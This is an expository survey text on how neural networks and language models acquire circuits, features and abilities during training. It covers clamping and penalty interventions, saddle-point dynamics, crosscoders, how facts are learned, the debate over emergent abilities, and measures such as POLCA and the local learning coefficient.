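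In this model, no part has to finish forming before the others can start. If the three numbers start equal, they stay equal throughout training. Each part depends to some degree on all the others, so the question of which comes first may have no answer for this kind of circuit. We can only ask how much the absence of each part slows the others.

The model also shows why clamping can reveal what a progress measure misses. Suppose a researcher takes checkpoints from an ordinary run, sets *b* and *c* to 1 in each one, and calculates the loss to measure how good *a* is at that point. The loss curve still has a plateau and a sudden drop, because *a* grew slowly and then quickly in that run. Clamping *b* and *c* throughout training instead shows how *a* would have grown if they had been in place from the start. Singh and colleagues made the same comparison in their transformer. A progress measure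 for copying changed suddenly, but copying developed smoothly when they supplied everything else from the start. This implies that copying developed suddenly in the ordinary run because of the other parts.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small transformer. Three of them grow much larger than the rest and together form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head still formed, even slightly sooner, so the other 16 were not prerequisites. This intervention complements clamping, which supplies what a circuit needs, by removing what it should not need.

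### Saddle points and learning in stages

The toy model learns slowly at first because it starts near a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost flat. At the saddle point, *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, every gradient is zero, but the surface slopes down in some directions and up in others. Increasing all three numbers together lowers the loss, while increasing two and decreasing the third raises it.

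The loss surface near zero is flatter when the toy model has more parts. Moving all three parts from 0 to a small value *ε* lowers the loss by about *ε*³, whereas in a model with only two parts the loss falls by about *ε*². For *ε* = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.001 with three parts and 0.01 with two. Singh and colleagues suggest that the transformer's plateau at 50% accuracy may also be near a saddle, although they prove this only for the toy model.

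Saxe and colleagues (2014, 2019) studied the same kind of behaviour in deep linear networks. These networks have no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix could compute the same function as the trained network, but the network's weights multiply each other, which is enough to create plateaus and sudden drops in the loss during training. Barez and colleagues summarise the result as *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, in which the network stays near one saddle for a while, quickly learns a pattern in the data, and then stays near the next. It tends to learn the strongest patterns, those that account for most of the relation between inputs and outputs, before the weaker ones.

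A model can learn two patterns, of strength 3 and 1, with a separate pair of weights for each and losses of (3 − *ab*)²/2 and (1 − *de*)²/2. If all four weights start at 0.01 and the updates are the same size as before, the strong pattern is half learned after about 170 updates and the weak one after about 460. From about update 210 to update 350, the strong pattern is almost complete and the weak one has barely begun, so the total loss stays nearly flat.

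The network would learn the strong pattern before the weak one in every run. But the two pairs of weights never interact, so preventing the network from learning the strong pattern would not delay the weak one at all. We should therefore expect some networks to learn in a consistent order even when no stage depends on an earlier one. Someone looking only at checkpoints from these runs might wrongly conclude that the weak pattern builds on the strong one.

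Other kinds of neural networks also learn simple functions before complex ones. But Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has fully established how saddle-to-saddle dynamics relate to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

### Suppressing and promoting grammatical attention

Chen and colleagues intervened on a larger model, BERT. Its grammatical attention heads appeared just before its scores on a grammar test rose, with both changes falling between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one such head might link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another might link it to the verb "builds".

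The grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical (one might have "themselves" where the other has "himself"), but only one is acceptable, and the model has to give it the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

To test whether the improvement needed the attention heads, the team added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically related words)

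For each related pair, the added term uses the highest attention that any head gives in each direction, so a single specialised head is enough to raise it. A positive *λ* penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative *λ* rewards and promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three seeds:

| Grammatical attention | Loss on masked words | Grammar test | Other language tasks (GLUE) |
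|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

When the team suppressed the structure throughout training, neither the structure nor the grammar score rose sharply as usual. When they changed when the structure appeared, the rise in the grammar score shifted too, and still came after it. This is much stronger evidence that the grammar ability depends on the structure than the order seen in ordinary runs, because if the two developed independently, shifting one would not shift the other.

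The structure seems necessary for the sharp rise in the grammar score and its last seven percentage points, but not for much of the model's grammatical ability. With the structure suppressed, the model still scored 67%, well above chance. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that grammatical ability requires the structure, though they acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of what it had lost. Promoting the structure did not raise the final grammar score, and it made everything else worse.

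The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models no longer directed most of their attention to the nearest words. They may have lost useful information about nearby words, grammatical or not. Chen and colleagues accept that the true prerequisite could be something closely related to the structure they measured.

### Briefly suppressing a structure

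The suppressed models also improved abruptly, but earlier, at around step 6,000, and for a while they were ahead of the ordinary model. This early improvement was in predicting masked words from long stretches of text. Predictions from shorter stretches improved only later, so the models seem to have learned to use broad context before local context. The team inferred that grammatical attention normally competes with this alternative, and asked whether a model could benefit from both.

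A penalty suppressed the structure only at the start of training and was then removed. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner than in ordinary training and rose more sharply, but after a long one it never rose sharply. Removing the penalty while the alternative was developing left the models worse on every measure than removing it earlier or later. The effect of an intervention during training can therefore depend on when it ends, even if nothing else changes.

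The best schedule, 3,000 steps of suppression, had a small benefit: the loss after 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. Scores on grammar and other tasks did not improve significantly. The team chose this schedule because it gave the lowest test loss, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The experiment is better evidence that early strategies affect what follows than that suppressing them improves models.

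### What clamping and penalties can prove

Clamping can show that a missing part was slowing the formation of the others. Smeared keys worked similarly, by building part of the induction circuit into the architecture. But even if supplying a part speeds up the formation of the rest, that does not prove the part is necessary.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped a second-layer head so that it attended only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task smoothly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. It could therefore answer correctly without that head matching correctly, although the ordinary circuit relies on that match.

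Penalising a structure tests more directly whether a behaviour can develop without it. But the behaviour may fail to appear because of a side effect of the penalty, or appear because the network has learned a substitute for the structure. A penalty also applies continuing pressure that training has to balance against the main task, whereas a clamp fixes a value outright.

The choice between clamping and a penalty often depends on what researchers already know. To clamp a part, they need to understand the circuit well enough to calculate that part's ideal activations for every input. A penalty requires only a quantity they can measure and differentiate, so it is easier to use on a model such as BERT. The most convincing evidence for a prerequisite would combine interventions to show that the later part fails to form when the earlier one is blocked, forms sooner when the earlier one is supplied,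 and shifts in time when the earlier one does.

Promoting a structure does not guarantee that the model uses it, as the unchanged grammar score in BERT suggests. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) checks for this. It trains models with up to a billion parameters on data that either encourages or discourages induction, then ablates the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads.

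### Steering circuits through the training data

Several recent interventions change what the model trains on instead of its activations. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) changed how much particular tokens counted in the loss. Suppressing the tokens that induction helps to predict almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving these tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and end up with higher prefix-matching scores. This model had only 3 million parameters, according to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). That paper suppressed copying throughout training by leaving parts of the text out of the loss, in order to study other kinds of in-context learning.

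These experiments show that the circuit forms only if it lowers the loss on the training data, which clamping experiments assume. They are weaker evidence about how the circuit's parts depend on each other, because all of the parts together help predict the reweighted tokens.

*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) tests separately for previous-token information, matching and the transport of the copied value, a division much like the three subcircuits in the Omniglot task. The previous-token part became usable before the others. The heads that ranked highest for each role changed while the circuit was forming, so a working connection between the roles has to form, but it doesn't depend on a particular set of heads. Singh and colleagues' network also had three interchangeable previous-token heads, any of which could support at least one strong induction head.

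The researchers used this order to select the first 1.2 billion tokens of training, then returned to ordinary sampling from the same dataset. After 100 billion tokens, the model still had a lower validation loss than with ordinary training, whereas the benefit of the brief suppression in BERT faded. In a separate model with 350 million parameters, training the circuit early also improved the later learning of stored facts. But an advantage over ordinary data does not show that the parts had to come in that order. To test that, researchers would have to train a model on the same early text with the order of the parts reversed.

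## The order in which language models acquire features and abilities

Singh and colleagues could clamp parts of a circuit because they knew what each part should compute. During pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, a language model acquires far more abilities than anyone can describe that precisely. Most evidence about their order therefore comes from observing ordinary training runs. Models first learn how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow which, and then longer patterns. This order is broadly similar across models, but the reasons for it are harder to establish.

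### From common tokens to sentences

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on the same 5.1 billion tokens, each with a different seed and shuffling of the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end, and had the models complete short passages.

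After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models generally wrote coherent but often repetitive sentences.

The team also compared the transformers with *n*-gram models, which predict a token by counting what followed the previous *n* − 1 tokens in the training text. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, while a bigram (2-gram) model uses the preceding token. The transformers' predictions most resembled the unigram model's at around step 1,000, and then those of the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order.

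### The bias towards low-order statistics

A similar sequence appears in networks that classify images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks use low-order statistics first and higher-order ones only later, and called this a distributional simplicity bias. The order of a statistic is the number of variables it combines. The average brightness of one pixel is a first-order statistic, and the way two pixels vary together is second-order.

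They tested this on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made copies of the training set that preserved only some of its statistics, trained the same network on each copy, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. The crudest copy kept only the averages and pairwise relations within each class, so its images looked like coloured noise. For about 50 steps, the network trained on it classified real photographs as well as the network trained on real ones. With a more realistic copy, the two networks' accuracies matched for about 1,000 steps, and with the most realistic one for about 2,000.

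The team could follow the process exactly in a single neuron that separates two classes. Let *m* be the difference between the average inputs of the two classes and *C* the covariance within the classes, which measures how pairs of inputs vary together. The neuron's weights first point along *m*, then turn towards *C*⁻¹*m*, and later receive a correction that depends on fourth-order statistics. The function never becomes more complex, because a single neuron can only draw a flat boundary between classes, but the statistics that determine the boundary's position do.

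Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by training networks on real data and testing the checkpoints on artificial data. If a checkpoint relies only on low-order statistics, changing those statistics should change its answers, and removing the higher-order ones should not reduce its accuracy. When they edited images of one class to match the averages and covariances of another, one family of networks assigned over 40% of them to the new class after about 1,000 training steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

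The same test works on text because *n*-gram frequencies are statistics of order *n*. The token at each position can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's entry. Averaging one entry over many texts then gives the frequency of its token, and averaging the product of two entries at neighbouring positions gives the frequency of that pair. Text generated by a bigram model therefore has the right first- and second-order statistics for neighbouring tokens and no further structure.

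Belrose and colleagues measured the Pythia models' loss on artificial unigram and bigram text at each checkpoint. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. The rise is the most informative part because it shows the models starting to rely on longer patterns, which the artificial text lacks. The team attributes the later fall to in-context learning, since a model can infer from the text that it consists of random word pairs. In the largest model, the loss began to decrease over the course of each passage, but the team compared only six checkpoints, so this matches the timing of the later fall only loosely.

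The curves hardly differed across seeds. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the result using copies of a natural-language dataset and finds that transformers first learn interactions among a few tokens, then among progressively more.

The order in which models acquire features and abilities is more consistent between models than the timing. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so its low points come after roughly 130–510 million tokens. Chang and colleagues' models most resembled a unigram model after more steps but only 33 million tokens. The two sets of results use different measures, but their timings don't match in either steps or tokens.

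*Position* (2026) raises another explanation, that networks learn frequent patterns first and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be low-order. Frequency and order are hard to separate in ordinary text because a longer sequence can never be more frequent than the shorter ones inside it. Every occurrence of "of the first", for example, is also an occurrence of "of the". Comparing a common three-token phrase with a rare pair would be a better test.

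### One million learning curves

Chang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison by following individual tokens. They chose one million tokens in passages outside the training data and recorded each token's surprisal at every checkpoint. Surprisal is the loss measured in bits, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token.

To determine when a model learned a token, they fitted a smooth curve to the token's surprisal and found where the curve first crosses the midpoint between chance and its minimum. With 50,000 possible tokens, chance is about 15.6 bits, so a token whose surprisal eventually falls to 3.6 bits counts as acquired when the curve first reaches 9.6 bits.

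A token's frequency in the training text explained 76% of the variation in these dates. Adding five more properties, including the token's probability given the previous four tokens and its part of speech, raised this only to 78%. Frequency explained only 27% of the variation in how well the models finally predicted a token, and the local context added another 33 percentage points.

The dates can be misleading for tokens that the models hardly learn. If a token's surprisal never falls below 15 bits, the halfway point is 15.3, which it may reach within the first few hundred steps. The team examined 122 tokens that were very improbable in their local context but had some of the earliest dates. For 96% of them, surprisal never fell more than 5% below chance.

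The loss on many individual tokens rises and falls abruptly during training, while the average loss declines smoothly. One example is the token "lane" in the second appearance of the name "fastlane" in a passage about that app-release tool. These swings recur across training runs. A token's loss curve in one run is typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves are.

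Chang and colleagues conclude that some abilities can develop only after others, or at least only once the model reaches a particular state. The runs read the text in different orders, so no particular batch can explain a sudden change that all of them share. The mixture of text also stayed the same throughout, so the model itself must have been in a different state just before the change than at the start.

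The second, weaker conclusion is safer. The two patterns in the saddle-point example were learned in a fixed order, each after a plateau, although neither depended on the other. The weaker pattern needed its own weights to grow more. Chang and colleagues themselves cite Evanson and colleagues (2023), who found that language models acquire grammatical abilities in a consistent order even though most of these abilities improve in parallel from the start of training.

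### Matching features between checkpoints

Surprisal shows when a model's predictions improve, but not what the model uses to make them. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) point out in *Crosscoding Through Time* that researchers cannot directly compare features from dictionaries learned separately for each checkpoint.

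A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. It reads the activations that the same token produces at every checkpoint and calculates a single strength *f*ᵢ for each feature *i*. Each feature has a separate direction *d*ᵢₜ for each checkpoint *t*. The crosscoder then rebuilds the activation *x*ₜ at each checkpoint as

*x̂*ₜ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢₜ + *b*ₜ

where *b*ₜ is a constant. In its standard form, the loss is

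Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖² + *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second, weighted by *λ*, penalises using many features. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, giving it a long direction there raises both terms, so training shrinks that direction almost to zero. Lengths of 0.02, 0.9 and 1.0 at three checkpoints would mean the feature formed between the first and the second.

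Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to detect the feature from that checkpoint's activations alone. The probe's error tended to be smaller at checkpoints where the feature's direction vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

A feature can exist without affecting the task that interests a researcher. Bayazit and colleagues therefore date a feature by its effect. They start from the difference

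log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(right word)

and ask how much it changes when the feature's strength is set to zero. This change is the feature's indirect effect, IEₜ, at checkpoint *t*. They estimate it from gradients, since ablating every feature separately would take too long. The *relative indirect effect* is a checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

with *s* running over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. If the effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the shares are 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. The shares do not show how large the effects are, or whether the feature helped or hindered. Bayazit and colleagues also compare only two or three checkpoints at a time, so they can place a change between two checkpoints but cannot say whether it was sudden.

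### From word pieces to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues studied billion-parameter models from the Pythia, OLMo and multilingual BLOOM families. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, choosing checkpoints around changes in accuracy or activations. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Pythia's accuracy on it rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Agreement with irregular plurals came before agreement across an intervening clause.

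The table gives the relative indirect effects of some Pythia features at three later stages.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

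Features for particular tokens generally began to matter earlier than features for grammatical classes. New features continued to gain influence after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. These dates mark when a feature began to influence agreement, which may be long after the model first predicted the relevant words. The preposition feature, for example, affected agreement almost exclusively in the final checkpoint, even though the model had surely processed and predicted prepositions long before then.

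The team describes a shift in BLOOM from features for single languages to features shared between them. The shift was uneven. A feature for relative pronouns such as "que" and "who" already responded to five languages and mattered about equally at all three checkpoints. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the most important agreement features fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose between 55 and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others.

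Early features are also harder to interpret, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the apparent progress towards abstract features may therefore arise because people recognise later features more easily.

Ge and colleagues tracked features on a finer time scale by training crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Features that were present in the random initial weights weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. At about the same point, the directions of most features rotated to nearly a right angle from their earlier directions, and afterwards they rotated more slowly.

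Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase, in which the model learns unigram and bigram frequencies, and a later feature phase. The models' predictions came close to the true frequencies before step 1,000. The boundary between the phases is probably less sharp than their names suggest, because Bayazit and colleagues found token detectors that affected agreement in Pythia at 1 billion tokens, or roughly step 500.

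More complex features tended to peak later, but the relation was weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in peak times.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that respond where induction applies appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues note that this order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But these steps don't match when the heads form, because Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that prefix matching in Pythia begins to rise at about step 390. A feature in one middle layer that responds where induction applies may develop long after the heads that perform induction, so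 when it appears relative to other features is weak evidence about what the circuit needed to form.

### Frequency and dependence in learning facts

An intervention can separate the two main explanations for a fixed order. If one ability comes later only because its examples are rarer, making them more common should bring it forward. If it depends on a mechanism that forms slowly, supplying that mechanism should bring it forward even with the same data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did both in *How do language models learn facts?*

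In one study, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on each person's facts using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its loss then stayed flat at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, that level would be ln 200, or about 5.3. The model began to connect people with their facts only after this plateau. At the same time, it began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

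The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. This suggests a statistical explanation: the model must see several biographies of a person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person. But the model's internals were also changing during the plateau. In the finished model, early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, the MLP layers retrieve facts about that person, and a later attention layer selects the fact needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues argue that until this last connection forms, the error signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace reaches the name only weakly, so the MLP layers learn the facts slowly.

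They tested this with *attention patching*. They saved a model at various points in training, then trained another from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those of the saved model. An attention pattern is only a measure of how much each position draws on every other, so it does not depend on the directions in which a network stores information. Attention patching therefore avoids the mismatch that Singh and colleagues encountered when they transplanted weights.

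The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the plateau. The number of biographies seen per person therefore cannot by itself explain the delay. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 made the new model learn facts more slowly than those of an untrained model did. At those steps, the original model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, which help it learn the overall frequencies, and largely ignored the name. The first stage therefore came before the second but was not a prerequisite for it.

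The team also changed the length of the plateau by making some people more common than others in the data, giving the *i*-th person a probability proportional to 1/*i*^*α*. With *α* = 0, everyone is equally common, while with *α* = 0.7, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest when *α* was between 0.6 and 0.8. More uneven data lengthened it again, probably through overfitting, and the model took longer to learn about rare people once the plateau had ended.

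Training on a small group of people first and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off. The final model recalled more facts than one trained on everyone throughout, probably because the attention circuit, once formed on frequently repeated people, also works for the rest.

Frequency and dependence act together here, because repetition helps the circuit form and the circuit then makes other facts easier to learn. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that similar plateaus occur for individual tasks in natural text, but their experiments used only artificial biographies. In the ordinary training runs of Chang and colleagues, a frequency effect could also act partly through mechanisms that common tokens help to build.

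### Does grokking occur in pretraining?

This plateau is not grokking, because the model had not yet fitted the facts in its training data. Li and colleagues claim in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) that a grokking-like delay does occur in language models, but for parts of the data rather than across the whole model at once.

The idea is plausible, given the abrupt changes that Chang and colleagues found for individual tokens. But a delay in pretraining is harder to interpret than one in modular addition. The modular-addition networks were trained on their whole training set thousands of times, and the held-out pairs followed the same rule. Chang and colleagues trained their models on only about six passes through the text, and many large models are trained on most of their text once. With so little repetition, a model has much less opportunity to memorise an example before it learns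 something general, and weight decay has less time to remove what the model has memorised from a fixed set of examples.

The choice of test can also produce a delay between the fall in training loss and the rise in test scores, even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose researchers pick training passages whose loss falls early and find that scores on a reasoning benchmark rise much later. Passages full of common words will have a low loss early because frequency largely determines when a model learns a token, while the benchmark may require something harder.

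A stricter test would pair each training passage with an unseen one of the same kind whose words and phrases are equally common. In local grokking, loss would fall on the training passages first and on the unseen ones much later. Passages that occur many times in the training text are most suitable for this test, because a model is most likely to memorise them before it generalises. To link the delay to a mechanism, researchers would also need a measure like the excluded loss used for modular addition.

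## Finding transitions without knowing the mechanism in advance

Researchers can calculate a measure like excluded loss only for a circuit they have already worked out. For most abilities of a language model, they have only a training curve that bends. They then have to find out whether anything inside the model changed abruptly and, if so, which predictions the change affected.

### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

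Sometimes a bend in a performance curve comes from how the answers are scored. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and many such abilities seemed to arrive without warning as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring.

Take the earlier example of an answer that needs ten correct tokens. As each token becomes more likely to be right, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low and then climbs:

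| Chance that each token is right | Fully correct answers | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy on each element of an answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, and the share of fully correct answers rises by 11 percentage points. From 0.80 to 0.95 it makes only one and a half fewer errors, but the share rises by 49 points. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At 0.50, about one answer in a thousand is fully correct, so there would usually be none in a test of 100 questions.

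Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability.

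These results compare models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one run. A jump in exact-match accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism changed abruptly.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities under continuous scores. It also questions the BIG-Bench analysis's test for emergence, which divides the total gain in score by a typical gain between successive model sizes. If four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

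### Late starts and divided outcomes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied continuous scores to the checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, all three models stayed at about 25% accuracy until their overall training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The average probability of the correct option also began to rise only at that loss. The pattern was the same on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese.

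A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so it can improve even if the model has learned nothing about which answers are correct. On questions with four options, a model that gives 70% to one option at random and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it gives every option 25% instead, the score improves to 0.75, although the correct option gets 25% on average in both cases.

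The objection does not hold for these two tests, because the flat stretch does not depend on a cut-off in the score. But the results show a late start more than a sudden change, since performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs with different random seeds. It tests addition models on problems of unfamiliar lengths and scores each model by its highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no cut-off. The runs still fall into separate groups, so the models do end up with different abilities. The comparison does not show how quickly any one model changed.

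Another reply, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Both describe a model's output text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be. The swings that Chang and colleagues found in the surprisal of individual tokens are more convincing, because surprisal is continuous and the swings recurred across seeds.

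Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They regard it as an open question which of the other jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth loss

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed the *quantization model* to explain how abrupt learning could produce a smooth overall loss curve. It assumes that a network's abilities consist of many separate units, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some quanta help with a large share of the text and others with very little, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

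Suppose the *k*-th quantum matters for a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*², and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the text where it matters. After the model learns ten quanta, about 6% of the removable loss is left, and after 100, about 0.6%. Learning the hundredth quantum removes only about 0.006% of the original removable loss. Nobody would notice that step on the overall loss curve, even if the model learned the quantum in a single update. The removable loss left after *n* quanta is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, a smooth power law like those observed when researchers train larger models or use more data.

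Smooth loss curves fit both this model and gradual learning, so researchers have to find the individual jumps to confirm the model.

### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that searches for such jumps without a list of abilities to test. The method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), follows each token's loss separately and also splits it by the direction in which the weights are moving. The split is needed because one token may need several skills that the model learns at different times.

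Every update moves all the weights at once, and we can describe that move as a distance along each of several perpendicular directions. For one token and one direction, the change in loss is approximately

slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

where slope and curvature describe how that token's loss changes along the direction. Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −3 along one direction and −5 along another, and the weights move by 0.2 along the first and −0.1 along the second. Ignoring curvature, the contributions are −0.6 and +0.5. The token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.1 and hides two much larger changes.

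The team chose the directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly at each of a series of checkpoints. They added up each token's contributions over training to get one curve for each token and direction. A clustering algorithm then grouped the tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

They first tried this on a nine-million-parameter transformer that added pairs of three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has its own loss curve, so clustering the ordinary losses was enough to separate the digits. But it could not distinguish digits that had received a carry from the column to their right from digits that had not. In the cluster with the most carries, only 51% of the digits had received one. An unsorted mixture would contain nearly as many, since 45% of random additions carry into the tens column.

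| What the team clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Changes in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss divided by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss divided by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

A hidden breakthrough is one that begins on average after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. The comparison is somewhat biased towards POLCA because it clusters the tokens separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one very pure cluster than a single clustering of the ordinary loss. But a cluster with 90% carries appeared in one of the top two directions, so the result does not depend on searching through all of them. The team dated breakthroughs with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which returns a point of greatest bend even on a gentle curve,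 so some of the 36% may be gradual changes.

The same method found grammatical clusters in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One cluster contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Of the 26 directions the team kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. For each direction, they discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average more than half of the total, so the clusters cover only what the direction helped the model learn.

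Kangaslahti's team did not ablate the directions, so the results don't establish that the model needs a particular direction in order to carry. They show that a flat overall loss can hide a change in how well a model predicts a recognisable group of tokens. POLCA is difficult to apply to larger models because it requires closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

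### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures the loss surface around a checkpoint, so it needs no list of abilities and no labels for the data. Its measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can compute the same function. The LLC describes how quickly the set of good nearby weights shrinks as we require a lower loss.

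Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most *ε* above the loss at the checkpoint. For small *ε*, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^λ

and the exponent *λ* is the LLC. (It has nothing to do with the *λ* used earlier for the strength of a penalty.) If the model has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the condition *w*² ≤ *ε* allows a range proportional to *ε*^½, so *λ* is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the surface is flatter at the bottom and *λ* is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing.

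For an ordinary bowl in *d* dimensions, *λ* is *d*/2. For neural networks it is usually much smaller than that, because many changes to the weights cancel out. In the toy model of the induction circuit, the loss was (1 − *abc*)²/2. Increasing *a* and reducing *b* to match leaves the product unchanged, so near a solution only one combination of the three numbers affects the loss, and *λ* is ½ instead of the 3/2 of an ordinary three-dimensional bowl.

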